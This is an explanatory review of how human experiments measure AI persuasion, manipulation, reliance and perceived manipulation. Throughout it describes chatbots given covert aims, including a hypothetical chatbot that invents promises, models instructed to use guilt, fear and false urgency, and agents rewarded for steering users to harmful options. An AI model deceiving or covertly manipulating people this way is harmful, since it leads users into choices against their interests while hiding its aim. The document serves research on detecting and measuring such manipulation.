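# Measuring manipulation, reliance and freedom to disagree in human studies of AI persuasion

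## Why agreement alone is not enough to judge a persuasion study

Research on AI persuasion studies how conversations with AI systems change what people believe or do. Persuasion, broadly, is any communication meant to produce such a change, whether about a tax, a conspiracy theory or a gift to charity. The AI systems are mostly chatbots built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write replies and so can answer a person's objections as they come up. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, notes that the skill that might help someone quit smoking could also make it easier to swindle them.

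Most experiments report only how much more the people who talked to the chatbot came to agree, give or cooperate than people who did not. This difference is good evidence that the conversation had an effect, and of how big the effect was. But a chatbot can produce the same difference with sound arguments or with invented ones.

### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, researchers recruit and pay participants through an online panel. Each participant reads a statement of opinion and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to one of two groups. Each participant in the treatment group chats with a chatbot that has hidden instructions to argue for the statement. Those in the comparison group do something else, often chatting with an AI about a neutral subject. Everyone then rates the same statement again.

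Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured, so a difference at the end must come from the conversation or from chance. People might also shift their answers because they have spent ten minutes typing to a machine, or because they are answering for the second time. Giving one group a neutral chat means both groups share those influences. Recording each person's first answer mainly makes the results more precise, since analysts can adjust for where each person started.

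The effect is the average final agreement in the treatment group minus the average in the comparison group. If the first group ends at 60 and the second at 50, the effect is 10 points. Researchers often call these "percentage points", which can mislead. A 10-point effect could come from everyone moving a little, so it doesn't show that one person in ten changed sides. When outcomes use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation of people's answers, which measures how widely the answers spread around their average.

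In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran this procedure on 76,977 people in the UK, with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

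Many of these experiments are preregistered, meaning that the researchers file a dated public record of their hypotheses, measures and analyses before collecting the data. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Practical routes to preregistration*, describe the simplest way to do this, which is to fill in a form on a repository such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted. Any later change to the form leaves a trace, so readers can see which decisions came before the results. This matters because a team with six outcomes and several defensible ways to analyse each has many chances to find something that looks like an effect, and can easily decide afterwards that this was the hypothesis all along. Preregistration only helps if researchers follow their plans. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a paper on sports science, cites an examination of 459 registered psychology studies in which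 52% omitted registered hypotheses and 57% added new ones. A team can also follow its plan exactly and still measure only agreement, if that is the only outcome the plan lists.

### How strong the effects have become

AI systems can now out-argue people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Each participant exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human persuader and was not told which. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts had time to prepare and could win cash prizes.

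In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved participants' views on ten UK policy questions by an average of 13.9 points relative to a neutral chat, 6.0 points more than the debaters did. Some debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at key moments, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved participants by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than the AI.

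The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable. This follow-up was not preregistered. The participants had also agreed to talk for pay, unlike most people who encounter a chatbot's arguments. Still, the immediate effects are large enough that it matters how the AI produces them.

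The AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come largely from making more claims. Without constraints, it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12, and its advantage disappeared. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

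In the earlier experiments on the 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the prompting and training methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. So a researcher who picks the best chatbot by its effect on agreement may well pick one that makes more false claims.

There is a good case for measuring what people do as well as whether they agree, though this does not fully solve the problem. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points, while support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes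 most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate relation could go undetected, but in the second experiment the prompt that told the model to give facts about the issue did best on attitudes and worst on signatures.

So attitudes are a doubtful proxy for behaviour. But a count of signatures, like an agreement score, doesn't show whether people realised that the models were trying to persuade them, which the researchers had instructed the models not to reveal.

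### Cooperation and the public goods game

Researchers who want AI to make people more cooperative need to measure how people act when self-interest conflicts with the common good. They usually use the public goods game. In the version that *Conducting interactive experiments online* describes, four players each receive 20 points and simultaneously decide how many to keep and how many to contribute to a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the total contribution by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of how much each contributed.

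A player who contributes *c* tokens earns 20 − *c* + 0.4 × (the group's total contribution), because each token in the fund becomes 1.6 tokens and each of the four players gets a quarter of that. A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, and the other three get 0.4 each. Each player earns 32 tokens if all four contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. An individual always earns more by keeping tokens, whatever the others do, but the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

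The *cooperation gain* is how much more the treated group cooperates than the comparison group. In this game, it is the difference between the two groups' mean contributions.

*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) measured such a gain with 1,283 participants in a closely related game. Players in groups of up to five received ten tokens in each of five rounds. The group had to collect six tokens per player to avert a fictional flood, and if it fell short everyone had an 80% chance of losing that round's earnings. In the AI conditions, players chose an initial amount, chatted with an assistant for at least 30 seconds and then made their final choice. Players without an assistant contributed 6.30 tokens on average. With an assistant that argued for cooperation they contributed 6.62, a cooperation gain of 0.32 tokens, and groups averted the flood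 in 4.29 rounds out of five instead of 3.75. The benefit faded after the first few rounds. An assistant that argued for selfishness had a larger and more lasting effect, cutting contributions to 5.62, or to 5.41 when it tailored its arguments to the player's answers on an earlier test of social preferences.

How the assistant persuaded players deserves as much attention as the gain. The researchers prompted it to influence players "subtly", and recommended "subtle guilt about disappointing the team" for players who had tested as cooperative. In the exit survey, they asked players whether they had felt pressure to contribute more or less than others, and how the AI had influenced their contributions. They did not ask whether players felt manipulated or had checked anything the assistant told them.

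### Two chatbots with the same result

Suppose that players each have 20 tokens for one round of the four-player game. Without a chatbot, they contribute 10 tokens on average. Researchers try two chatbots, and the average rises to 12 with either one.

The open chatbot first tells players that the researchers have instructed it to encourage contributions. It explains how earnings are calculated and acknowledges that each player earns more by keeping the tokens. It also tells players that they can disagree or end the chat without penalty.

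The covert chatbot introduces itself as a neutral helper. It tells each player that the other three have already promised 18 tokens each, though nobody has promised anything. It also says that people who gave little in earlier sessions mostly regretted it, though there were no earlier sessions.

Each chatbot has a cooperation gain of 2 tokens. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) found a standard deviation of 7.12 tokens in a one-round game with the same endowment, though their players could also pay to punish one another. Using that figure, both gains are about 0.28 standard deviations. Average earnings also rise from 26 tokens to 27.2 in both groups. A larger sample would only estimate the same 2 tokens more precisely, and a preregistered comparison of the two chatbots would correctly report no difference between them.

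Players end up 1.2 tokens richer only on average, so how the chatbot persuaded them still matters. A player who adds 2 tokens gives up 1.2 of their own earnings and depends on the others to make up the loss. The covert chatbot's players accepted that risk because of promises nobody had made. A chatbot could also invent stingy partners to make players less generous, and in the flood game the selfish assistant was the one whose influence lasted.

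Researchers can read the transcripts and check the claims, as the teams behind the large political experiments did. This would immediately expose the covert chatbot, but it would reveal much less about the players. Some may have doubted the promises and contributed anyway for other reasons. The transcripts also don't show whether the open chatbot's players used good judgement. They accepted true statements, but they might have accepted false ones just as readily, and this can't be tested with a chatbot that makes only true statements.

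The cooperation gain does not measure manipulation, reliance, checking or freedom to disagree. To assess manipulation, researchers need to know whether the chatbot won its 2 tokens by getting around the players' reasoning, for instance by hiding its aim, and whether the players felt that it had. Assessing reliance requires knowing whether the same players would have followed the chatbot when it was right and rejected its advice when it was wrong. For checking, researchers need to know whether anyone who heard about the promised 18 tokens looked for confirmation from another source before acting on the promise. Freedom to disagree depends on whether players could contradict the chatbot, ignore it or leave without pressure or penalty, and whether they knew they could.

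## What separates manipulation from persuasion

The covert chatbot in the public goods game invented promises, which almost anyone would call manipulative. It is harder to classify a chatbot that makes only true statements but hides its aim, or one that announces its aim and then makes people feel guilty. Researchers who want to treat manipulation as a harm have to decide which of these cases count, and philosophers have not agreed on an answer. The decision also affects how to read the existing evidence, because some prominent experiments on AI persuasion involve manipulation under one definition but not under another.

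### Four accounts of manipulation

The most influential definition in work on technology comes from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, such as a tendency to follow the crowd or a private worry about money. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected the decision. Covertness matters on this view because people can allow for an influence they know about. For example, a buyer who knows that the salesperson earns a commission can give less weight to the salesperson's praise of the product.

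The philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation as trying to make someone's mental states fall short of the standards that apply to them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised 2026). A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by making him jealous without cause.

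A parent who gives in to nagging and buys a phone may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions, which is a problem for this account. In 2025 Noggle widened the theory into a "Mistake Account", on which pressure manipulates people by getting them to act against their own better judgement. Whether pressure works that way is still disputed, as is the standard for calling a mental state faulty. If the standard is the manipulator's own view, researchers must settle what a language model believes before they can call its false claims manipulative, but if the standard is the facts, they only need to check the claims.

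Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Influence can be manipulative in this sense even when such reasons exist. For example, parents who know that vegetables are good for a child, but use whatever trick gets them eaten, are manipulating the child. The definition also fits a chatbot optimised purely for opinion change, since that process rewards changing opinions whether or not the chatbot reveals reasons.

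Klenk's main objection to the hidden-influence view is that it makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride, the view counts this as manipulation only if the buyer doesn't notice, although the salesman does the same thing either way. Susser and colleagues would call the case where the buyer notices a failed attempt at manipulation. That is a reasonable reply, but it still means that an alert participant and a distracted one could read the same message and only the distracted one would be manipulated. Klenk's own account avoids this problem, but it is broad enough to cover a good deal of ordinary parenting and perhaps coercion as well. Klenk accepts that much of what it covers may be permissible.

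Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't offer a single definition. They describe four features that a definition could draw on:

- *Incentive*: influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training. A video recommender that earns reward for watch time, for example, gains from making its users more predictable.
- *Intent*: the system behaves as though it is reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident and implies nothing about consciousness.
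- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. This is a matter of degree.
- *Harm*: the person would have been better off if the system had not acted.

Incentive, intent, harm and covertness are each hard to use as tests for manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never act on it, and researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. To judge harm, they must estimate how people would have changed without the AI and then decide whether the difference is bad, which is politically contentious when the change is in someone's opinions. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but they leave open how much a person must fail to understand for influence to count as covert.

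Manipulation is easier to tell from persuasion in an experiment than in an audit of a commercial system. The experimenter writes the chatbot's instructions, so its aim is on record, and decides whether to tell participants about that aim.

### Deception, coercion and nudging

Deceivers try to make someone believe something that the deceivers think is false. Susser et al. and Carroll et al. both treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since planting a false belief is one way to steer a decision covertly. A manipulator can also use only true statements, as in Carroll et al.'s example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

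Coercion changes a person's options but leaves their reasoning intact. The coercer removes every acceptable option but one, and the victim, who usually knows what is happening, rationally takes it. A chatbot that threatened to cancel participants' payment unless they contributed would be coercing them.

Nudging means arranging a choice so that people tend to choose a certain way, without removing any option or changing its cost. Starting the contribution slider at 20 tokens would be a nudge. Susser and colleagues think only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label helps people reflect, while putting the healthy food at eye level plausibly exploits a bias without their noticing. Susser and colleagues add that a manipulative nudge can be justified if it does enough good.

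Defining manipulation as any influence other than coercion or rational argument is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic pictures of the effects of smoking don't seem clearly manipulative, even when they tell the viewer nothing new. Asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour doesn't seem clearly manipulative either.

### Three cases that divide the definitions

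Suppose a chatbot tells players only true things about the public goods game, but never mentions that researchers have instructed it to raise contributions. On the hidden-influence view, this is manipulation if players couldn't easily discover the aim and the chatbot exploits a weakness in their decision-making. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that warns users about manipulation, omits the second condition and defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. By that looser definition, the chatbot manipulates every player it steers, even if it exploits no weakness.

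On Noggle's account, whether the chatbot manipulates players depends on which facts it selects. If it tells them that everyone earns 32 tokens when all contribute but omits that a lone free rider earns 44, they may form false beliefs about their incentives. If it gives both figures, their only remaining false belief is that the chatbot is impartial. On Klenk's account, it depends on whether the facts were chosen with any regard to showing players the reasons they have, or only for their effect on contributions.

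The petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues came close to this case, because the researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. On the looser hidden-influence view, those experiments measured manipulation, even where every claim was accurate.

A hidden aim may benefit the user, as when a lonely person seeks support from an assistant that has secret instructions to make people less dependent on AI. Susser and colleagues would still call this manipulation if it worked by exploiting a weakness, though perhaps justified manipulation. Noggle would object only if the assistant got its result through something like a false belief or unwarranted fear. For Klenk, the good intention is no defence if the method disregards the user's reasons. The case has every feature on Carroll and colleagues' list except harm, although they note that overriding someone's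 deliberation may itself be harmful.

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it leaves its target worse off. In research on cooperation, then, a gain to the group doesn't by itself excuse manipulating the players, on most views. The individual player usually doesn't benefit either, because each token contributed returns less than one token to the player who gave it.

In the last case, a chatbot says openly that its job is to raise contributions, and adds that three people will lose out if the player keeps the tokens. Because the player can see what the chatbot is doing, Susser and colleagues would not count this as successful manipulation. They suspect that most seemingly open guilt trips are failed attempts at concealment. Klenk replies with an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents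 will be sick with fear. She cancels the trip, even though she may know exactly why he is saying it.

Noggle's account draws a finer distinction, since some guilt about free riding may be appropriate but a great deal of guilt over two tokens is not. Carroll and colleagues handle the case least well. They propose that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. But a player who resents the guilt trip can still keep the tokens, so this isn't coercion in the usual sense of leaving only one acceptable option.

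Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying which feature of an influence prompts the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. Experimenters can follow this advice by recording separately whether the chatbot disclosed its aim, whether its claims were true and balanced, and whether it used guilt, fear or social pressure. Readers can then apply any of the four accounts to the results. A single yes-or-no label for manipulation loses that information, and so does measuring only covertness, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes backfires.

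### Process harm and outcome harm

Showing that someone was manipulated does not establish what harm it did. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that people can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs to test that claim.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two kinds of harm. *Process harm* lies in the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, so on this account manipulation always involves it, even when the attempt fails. *Outcome harm* occurs only when the manipulation changes a person's belief or behaviour against their interests. In the public goods game, the covert chatbot did process harm to every player it lied to, including those who ignored it. It did outcome harm only to those who gave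 more because of the lies and lost money as a result.

The ban on certain manipulative AI practices in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act depends on outcome harm. As Akbulut and colleagues quote it, the ban covers subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm. It would be hard to apply to a chatbot that tricks people out of a couple of tokens, however dishonest its methods.

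Researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on participants, so they can't directly produce what the Article prohibits in an experiment. Akbulut and colleagues instead measure smaller changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in, and they point out that small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society. They also argue for measuring process harm in its own right. A developer can observe how a model behaves before releasing it, but can only observe the consequences for millions of users afterwards.

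### Counting manipulative cues

To measure process harm without asking participants anything, researchers can examine the AI's messages. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- disparaging other people or groups as outsiders
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
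- false urgency or scarcity

The basic measure is the share of the model's messages that contain at least one cue. Because there were so many conversations, the researchers had another language model do the coding, after checking its judgements against 5,401 human annotations of 499 messages. A guilt appeal gets the same score whether or not the chatbot has declared its aim, which matches Klenk's view of the open guilt trip. The method would miss a hidden aim that a chatbot pursued politely with selected facts.

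The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering three subjects in each of three countries, the UK, the US and India. They randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions. Under *explicit steering*, the model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. Under *non-explicit steering*, it had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The remaining participants used no AI and read information cards, which also favoured one side.

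Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, read the cards or exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, and then rated their opinion again. They were then asked twice to act on their final view, and one of the requests involved giving up money.

| Subject | Decision | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy | Sign a petition | Donate some of a bonus to a campaigning non-profit |
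| Finance | Divide a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Consult a financial adviser | Invest an extra bonus in the chosen strategy |
| Health | Choose between two food supplements | Consult a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial supply |

The non-profits, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and participants learned this in the debriefing. The researchers stopped people from leaving the browser window during the study to prevent them from looking up the non-profits, so the results come from people who could not check.

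The analysis counted people who started on the opposite side from the AI's goal as persuaded only if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who started at the midpoint or on the same side as the goal counted if they became more convinced. Someone who moved from 10 to 45 towards the AI's side would not count, so these figures could leave out quite large changes.

Explicit steering made the model use manipulative cues much more often. In the policy studies, the only ones for which the researchers had validated the coding, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. If the cues were what changed people's minds, participants in the explicit steering group should have changed their views much more.

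Explicit steering mostly did not outperform non-explicit steering. On public policy, both AI conditions beat the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to sign petitions, with no significant difference between the two. In finance, both beat the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to invest their bonus, and explicit steering did better than non-explicit steering only at strengthening beliefs. In health, explicit steering reversed more beliefs than non-explicit steering or the cards, while people who talked to the non-explicitly steered model were less likely than card readers to strengthen their beliefs. Neither commitment task in the health studies showed a significant effect.

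Results for individual cues were also mixed. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging others and making people doubt their environment were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with what people did. These are correlations within conversations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The comparison between the two steering conditions is better evidence because it was randomised. It supports the researchers' conclusion that the frequency of manipulative cues does not *consistently* predict success, though the exceptions in finance and health rule out the claim that cues never help.

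The comparison with the cards is limited evidence about manipulation, because a conversation differs from a set of cards in many ways, including how much it can explain. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing because they took the form of reviews from a focus group. The outcome measure can't separate the effects of manipulation from those of argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call it *persuasive* efficacy.

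The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy studies, Indian participants were more willing to commit to action, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Findings from British or American participants, who make up most of the samples in this field, may not hold elsewhere.

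### Hidden aims and changed minds

Two smaller experiments study the same problem in other ways, both using GPT-4o, now an old model. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing tools for detecting manipulation identify the conversations that change people's beliefs. Its dataset, PUPPET, comes from conversations with 1,035 people in the UK and the US who asked for everyday advice about things like loneliness or whether to start investing.

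The experiment had six conditions. The assistant had a harmful hidden aim, a benign one or none, and it either tailored its replies to the person's profile or gave generic ones. With a harmful aim, it might encourage people to rely on it emotionally or buy things they didn't need. With a benign aim, it might encourage independence or point out cheaper options. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

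The researchers then ran the conversations through four published frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which produced nine scores. Only one score correlated significantly (0.137) with how far people's beliefs moved, and it was a general rating of how persuasive the assistant was rather than a detector of manipulation. The other eight correlations were between about −0.05 and 0.04.

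This fits the DeepMind result, but noise may explain part of that result. Belief changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points around an average of 3.3. The outcome was also the absolute size of the change, so a shift away from the assistant's position counted as much as an equal shift towards it.

The transcripts do contain some information about belief change, however. When Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating, the predicted changes correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46. On average, GPT-4o underestimated the changes, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated them. Some of the correlation may come from the initial rating alone, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to move up. Even so, predicting belief change and detecting manipulative language look like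 different tasks, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) measured whether people ended up with worse choices, which is closer to outcome harm. The 233 participants considered hypothetical purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI for at least ten turns and rated them again.

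One agent tried to help the user. Another had a hidden objective, with instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option. A third had the same objective plus a list of established psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the helpful agent, 61.4% with the hidden objective and 59.6% with the tactics added. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two agents.) In the emotional scenarios, the corresponding rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%.

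So the list of tactics did not increase the rate of harmful switching. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective alone is enough to sway people. But the agent without the list was also given each user's personality traits and instructed to reason about the user's vulnerabilities. The groups were also small, averaging 39 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the tactics. In the financial scenarios, the tactics did produce larger shifts in how people rated the options.

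A more basic gap in all three experiments is that none included an AI that pursued the same aim openly. The helpful agent in Sabour and colleagues' study differed from the other two both in its aim for the user and in concealing nothing, so the results can't show how much of the damage came from the concealment. To find out, researchers would need to give two groups the same chatbot with the same aim and tell only one group what that aim was.

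*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses belief change to judge whether its warnings protect people. This is defensible when the experimenters have given the AI a hidden aim, but it would be misleading for an ordinary chatbot whose influence might be benign.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

Another approach is to compare how an AI changes opinions with an example of good influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the example. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers policy questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. The comparison requires people to agree that this is a fair way to change minds, but not on which policies are right.

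The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects ranging from taxes to chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six language models. Three-quarters discussed one of the polls' topics with a model that had no instructions to persuade them, and the rest chatted about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the change in the original poll.

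The two were positively related, both for proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01), where *p* is the probability that chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong. People who had talked about travel showed no such relationship. The six models had very similar effects on opinions, although participants rated some as considerably more accurate and enjoyable than others.

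The polls had narrowed the opinion gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the chatbots left it essentially unchanged. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views are less likely to do.

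The researchers raise several objections to their own standard. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing material, so no poll is free of bias. The ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data come from the United States. Polls go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. An AI might also inform people better than a poll did, and a low score would then penalise it for doing well.

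The benchmark compares only where opinions ended up, which is its most serious limitation for studying manipulation. Hewitt and colleagues call it a procedural standard because its authority comes from a fair procedure, but they acknowledge that a chatbot could move people in the same direction by quite different means. A chatbot that told lies in favour of whatever the deliberating citizens had come to support would score well. The method therefore provides some evidence about whether an AI's overall influence is suspicious, but very little about process harm. It also needs a poll to compare with. To apply it to a public goods game, researchers would have to run the deliberation themselves, by letting some groups discuss the game with balanced information and measuring how much they then contributed.

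## Measuring whether people feel manipulated

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure how people experienced a conversation with a chatbot, because coding its messages for guilt trips or false promises shows only how it tried to influence them. *Perceived manipulation* is a participant's own report that someone tried to manipulate them. A high score matters whatever the chatbot did, because people who feel manipulated may regret taking part or avoid useful advice in future. However, a large experiment from August 2026 gives good reason to doubt that a high score also shows that manipulation took place.

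### The questionnaires

Most established questionnaires come from marketing. In 1995 Campbell introduced a six-item measure of *inferences of manipulative intent*, meaning a consumer's conclusion that an advertiser is persuading by inappropriate, unfair or manipulative means. People rate statements such as "The way this ad tries to persuade people seems acceptable to me." Other researchers later adapted the items to shops, and *Multidimensional Perception of Manipulation Scale Validation and Its Impact on Satisfaction* (Berthiaume, Rajaobelina and Ricard, 2024) quotes the adapted versions. All six measure whether the shopper approves of the store's atmosphere (whether it is fair, acceptable or annoying), so a shopper who notices manipulation and doesn't mind it would get a low score.

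Berthiaume and colleagues developed a longer scale from interviews with 20 consumers. Three of its 13 items are *cognitive* and concern noticing the attempt to influence ("Efforts were devoted to influencing my choices"). Five *behavioural* items concern what the merchant got the shopper to do, such as buying on impulse, and five *affective* items concern feeling trapped, cheated or angry. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a scale's reliability, approaches 1 as people answer the items more consistently. It was 0.75 for the cognitive items, 0.90 for the behavioural ones and 0.91 for the affective ones. The three scores correlated at only 0.23 to 0.48, so a single total would lose a lot of information. Shoppers with higher behavioural scores were slightly more satisfied with their visit when the analysis controlled for the other two scores.

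The researchers validated the scale on 225 Canadians, all of whom had already felt that a merchant was trying to manipulate them. The sample included no shoppers who felt fairly treated, so the data can't show whether the scale distinguishes them from shoppers who felt manipulated. Of the 225, 82% had made the purchase anyway, so people can feel manipulated without resisting.

*Persuasion knowledge* is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and of how they are doing it. Some scales measure people's general understanding of advertising, but an experimenter needs to know what people noticed in one conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) measured this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* with three items (alpha = 0.86), including "My conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion on the policy." People can agree with these items without objecting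 to the persuasion. For example, a patient whose doctor argues openly against smoking should agree with all three.

Many experimenters measure manipulation with a single item, which is quick but doesn't let them calculate Cronbach's alpha. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me", with a separate item for felt deception, "I feel deceived by my conversation partner." In the PUPPET experiment on hidden aims, Shen and colleagues asked how manipulative the partner was, and defined this as having a hidden incentive. The definition makes answers easier to compare, but commits the researchers to the view that manipulation is hidden influence. They also asked, in separate items, whether the partner was pushing the participant towards a harmful decision or a beneficial one.

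Two other approaches avoid asking people for an overall verdict on manipulation. In an experiment in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people talked to persuasive AI agents and then completed the TARES measures of ethical persuasion (alpha 0.83). These cover whether the agent seemed sincere, whether participants had enough information to decide, and whether the agent had presented potential downsides. Someone who has heard only one side will find the last question hard to answer, because they don't know what the agent left out.

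*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) measures how people felt about a single chatbot reply. Participants talked with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers showed them the chatbot's exact reply to the goodbye and asked how they had felt immediately after reading it, with several 100-point items each for emotions such as guilt and anger. Asking about a specific reply is a good idea for any study of manipulative messages, because a rating of the whole conversation can hide the effect of one guilt-tripping reply when the others were pleasant.

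Campbell's scale and the 13-item one would need to be tested with chatbots before anyone used them to study chatbots. Researchers have already used the other measures with AI, but using a measure doesn't validate it. A high alpha shows only that people answer the items consistently. To validate a measure of perceived manipulation as a sign of actual manipulation, researchers would have to show that scores rise when an AI manipulates people and stay low when it doesn't.

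### What people mean by manipulation

Answers also depend on what participants take "manipulation" to mean. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 UK adults to imagine someone trying to get them to do something they were reluctant to do. Participants placed 40 techniques on a scale from persuasion (1) through manipulation (4) to coercion (7). Presenting logical reasons averaged 1.9, eliciting guilt 4.5 and making threats 6.6. Participants also rated how harmful each technique was and how well it hid the speaker's intentions.

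Ratings on the influence scale rose with harm (correlation 0.42) but had no detectable relation to covertness (−0.05). Of all 40 techniques, participants thought being friendly and helpful hid the speaker's intentions best, yet they rated it 3.0, on the persuasion side of manipulation. Because manipulation sat in the middle of the scale, nobody could mark a technique as extremely manipulative without moving it towards coercion. Still, these participants seem to have cared more about harshness than concealment, which is central to Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. A polite chatbot with a hidden aim could get a low score even from people who understood what it was doing.

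Perceived manipulation also differs from perceived bias, the impression that someone favours one side. A campaigner who openly argues for a policy is biased without manipulating anyone.

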